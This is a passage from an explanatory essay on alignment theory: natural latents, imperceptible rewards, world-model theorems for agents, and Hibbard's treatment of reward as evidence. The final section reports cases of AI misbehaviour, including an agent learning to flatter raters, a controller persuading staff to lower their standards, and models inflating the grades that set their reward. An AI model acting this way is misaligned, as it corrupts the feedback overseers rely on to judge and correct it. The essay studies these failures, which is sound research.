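*Natural Latents* (2025) gives two conditions that guarantee a translation exists. In its setup, two agents make the same predictions about what they observe but may use different hidden, or *latent*, variables to explain those observations. One agent can be sure that the other's model contains its variable if that variable meets both conditions for some parts of the world.

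The temperature of a box of vials can illustrate both conditions, with the box's left and right halves as the parts. *Mediation* requires that once we know the box's temperature, learning about the left half tells us nothing more about the right half. *Redundancy* requires that either half alone be enough to work out the temperature.

The exact version of the guarantee has a short proof. Suppose another agent explains the connection between the two halves with its own variable M, so that the halves are independent given M. Each half determines the box's temperature. The temperature is therefore independent of itself given M, so it can have only one value for each value of M. This means M determines the temperature, whatever else the other agent's model contains.

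*Natural Latents* proves that the two conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. Natural latents also offer some protection against ontological crises. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, a new theory that explains how those parts interact will still contain the old theory's natural latents over them.

The guarantee doesn't determine which parts of the world to use. The natural latent is the bracket's temperature if we choose two probes on the same chilled bracket, but the vaccine's temperature if we choose the two halves of the box. *Natural Latents* acknowledges that agents still have to work hard to find out which words refer to which latents.

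Some things people care about also don't meet the conditions. A crack in one vial leaves no trace in the others, so it isn't a natural latent over them, though it matters to the patient who receives that vial. A system's model might still represent the crack, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

### Rewards that the agent cannot perceive

An objective can be well defined and still be impossible to learn. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents that don't perceive their reward but may be able to estimate it by experiment. In its first example, two states have different rewards but look and behave the same. The best action depends on which of two hypotheses about the environment is true, and no observation can distinguish them.

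To exclude such cases, the essay assigns rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every possible sequence of readings for every way the agent might act from now on. Two situations that no experiment could distinguish therefore have the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

The reward function must also preserve averages. Suppose state C leads to the same predictions as a fair coin toss between states A and B. No experiment can distinguish C from the coin toss, so under expected utility theory C's reward must be halfway between the rewards of A and B.

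If a reward function meets this condition and is continuous, some experiment that is certain to end gives an unbiased estimate of it, meaning that the experiment's average result equals the reward of the state in which it began. The experiment may destroy what it measures. For instance, a laboratory can use up a vial to test its potency, and the result still shows how potent the vial was before the test.

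The essay also proves a bound on *regret*, the reward an agent can expect to lose compared with one that knew the environment from the start. The learning algorithm chooses a plausible hypothesis, acts on it for a while, runs an experiment to estimate the reward, and repeats. The proof assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, though it may not know what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but may have to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. The proof also assumes that the experiments have a limited expected length and that the environment contains no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from.

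These rewards depend on more than the readings the agent gets. A controller that has chilled its probe could let the probe warm up and discover that the vaccine is spoiled, so "spoiled vaccine, chilled probe" and "safe vaccine, chilled probe" are different instrumental states. But if the controller permanently destroyed every way of checking the vaccine, the two would become the same state and have the same reward, which is why the assumption that there are no traps is important.

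The essay discusses a similar difficulty with the agent's own destruction. A bodyguard robot that is destroyed while blocking a bullet will never observe whether the person it was protecting survived. If all situations after its destruction lead to the same (empty) observations, they have the same reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer the one in which the person lives.

Instrumental rewards avoid ontological crises. Any model that predicts readings maps each of its states to an instrumental state, so the reward function applies to every such model. But a designer who starts with a reward function for one model still has to extend it to all instrumental states. The essay suggests choosing the simplest extension but leaves the question open, and it says there is no reason to expect de Blanc's translation to respect averages.

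The definition excludes objectives that nobody could learn, but it allows a reward for a cold probe as readily as one for cold vaccine, because experiments can detect both.

### What success at hidden goals requires

An agent that reliably achieves goals about hidden states must know something about how those states change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved a version of this for agents that see the full state and don't act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions.

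The proof shows how to extract the agent's knowledge by offering it choices. Suppose we ask the controller to make either at most *k* or more than *k* of its next 100 cooling attempts leave the vaccine safe, and its first action has to show which goal it has chosen. If cooling works 95% of the time, a good controller switches from the second goal to the first as *k* rises past about 95, so we can estimate the probability from the value of *k* at which it switches.

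The method works even with imperfect agents. If the controller achieves every goal of this kind at least 80% as often as the best possible policy, the estimate is wrong by at most about 0.05 with 100 attempts and 0.003 with 10,000. The environment must have a finite number of states, and each state must be reachable from every other, so someone would have to replace spoiled batches.

This differs from the representation theorems for preferences. *General agents contain world models* points out that a theorem like Leonard Savage's can fit beliefs and utilities to an agent's behaviour, but might do so even if the agent acts purely at random. The newer theorems recover the environment's real probabilities.

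Cifuentes calls the extension to hidden states "somewhat counterintuitive" because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then acts at random until it has made enough attempts. This works because the goals have no time limit, and Cifuentes warns that penalising delay might make the result false. The agent may also achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals concern observations instead of hidden states, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

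The theorem applies to agents that are good at a very large family of goals, which a controller with one fixed task may not be. It also assumes that we can give the controller a goal about the vaccine and that the controller's success depends on the vaccine itself. The theorem therefore shows what a capable agent must know once its goals refer to hidden states, but not how to make those goals refer to the right states.

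### Reward as evidence

In most reinforcement learning algorithms, the reward signal both defines success and gives the agent feedback on how successful its actions were. Hibbard's approach separates these roles. An agent can maximise a hidden quantity θ, such as the quality of its answers, and treat each rating *r* as evidence about it, for instance by assuming that *r* equals θ plus random noise. Such an agent has no direct reason to raise *r* by tampering, because that would only make the ratings less informative.

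This protection depends on the agent's model of how ratings arise. Suppose flattery makes raters more generous, but in the agent's model, ratings depend only on the quality of the answer. When ratings rise after flattery, the agent will conclude that flattery improves its answers, and it will flatter more. It treats the ratings as evidence but misinterprets them, just as an engineer would misread the probe by using its old calibration after someone had chilled it.

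An agent that learns its objective from people may also be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies agents that learn a reward function while already optimising it. One danger is that the agent steers the learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. For example, a controller that learned its standards from the staff could persuade them to accept weaker vaccine.

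Hibbard's book proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time. Everything the controller did could then be judged by the standards the staff held before it started work, so it would gain nothing by persuading them to change those standards. But the controller would also ignore any changes the staff later had good reason to make. The book also discusses systems that adapt as human values evolve. Such systems need a way to distinguish legitimate changes from those the system caused.

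*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is best understood as shaping a neural network during training, by strengthening whatever computations led to the reward, rather than as specifying how good an outcome is. It also argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main goal.

The self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting isn't clear evidence against this claim. Their models learned to inflate the grades that set their reward, but training could have strengthened the habit of writing high numbers without giving the models any goal that involved reward. The experiment doesn't show whether they acquired such a goal.

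If reward mainly shapes the network, training it on a state-based reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that state afterwards. Hibbard's results apply to agents that explicitly compute u(h) and choose the action with the highest expected value. Developers who train a network instead would also have to find out which objective it had learned, and as the apricot example showed, they can't do that just by watching it behave well in training.
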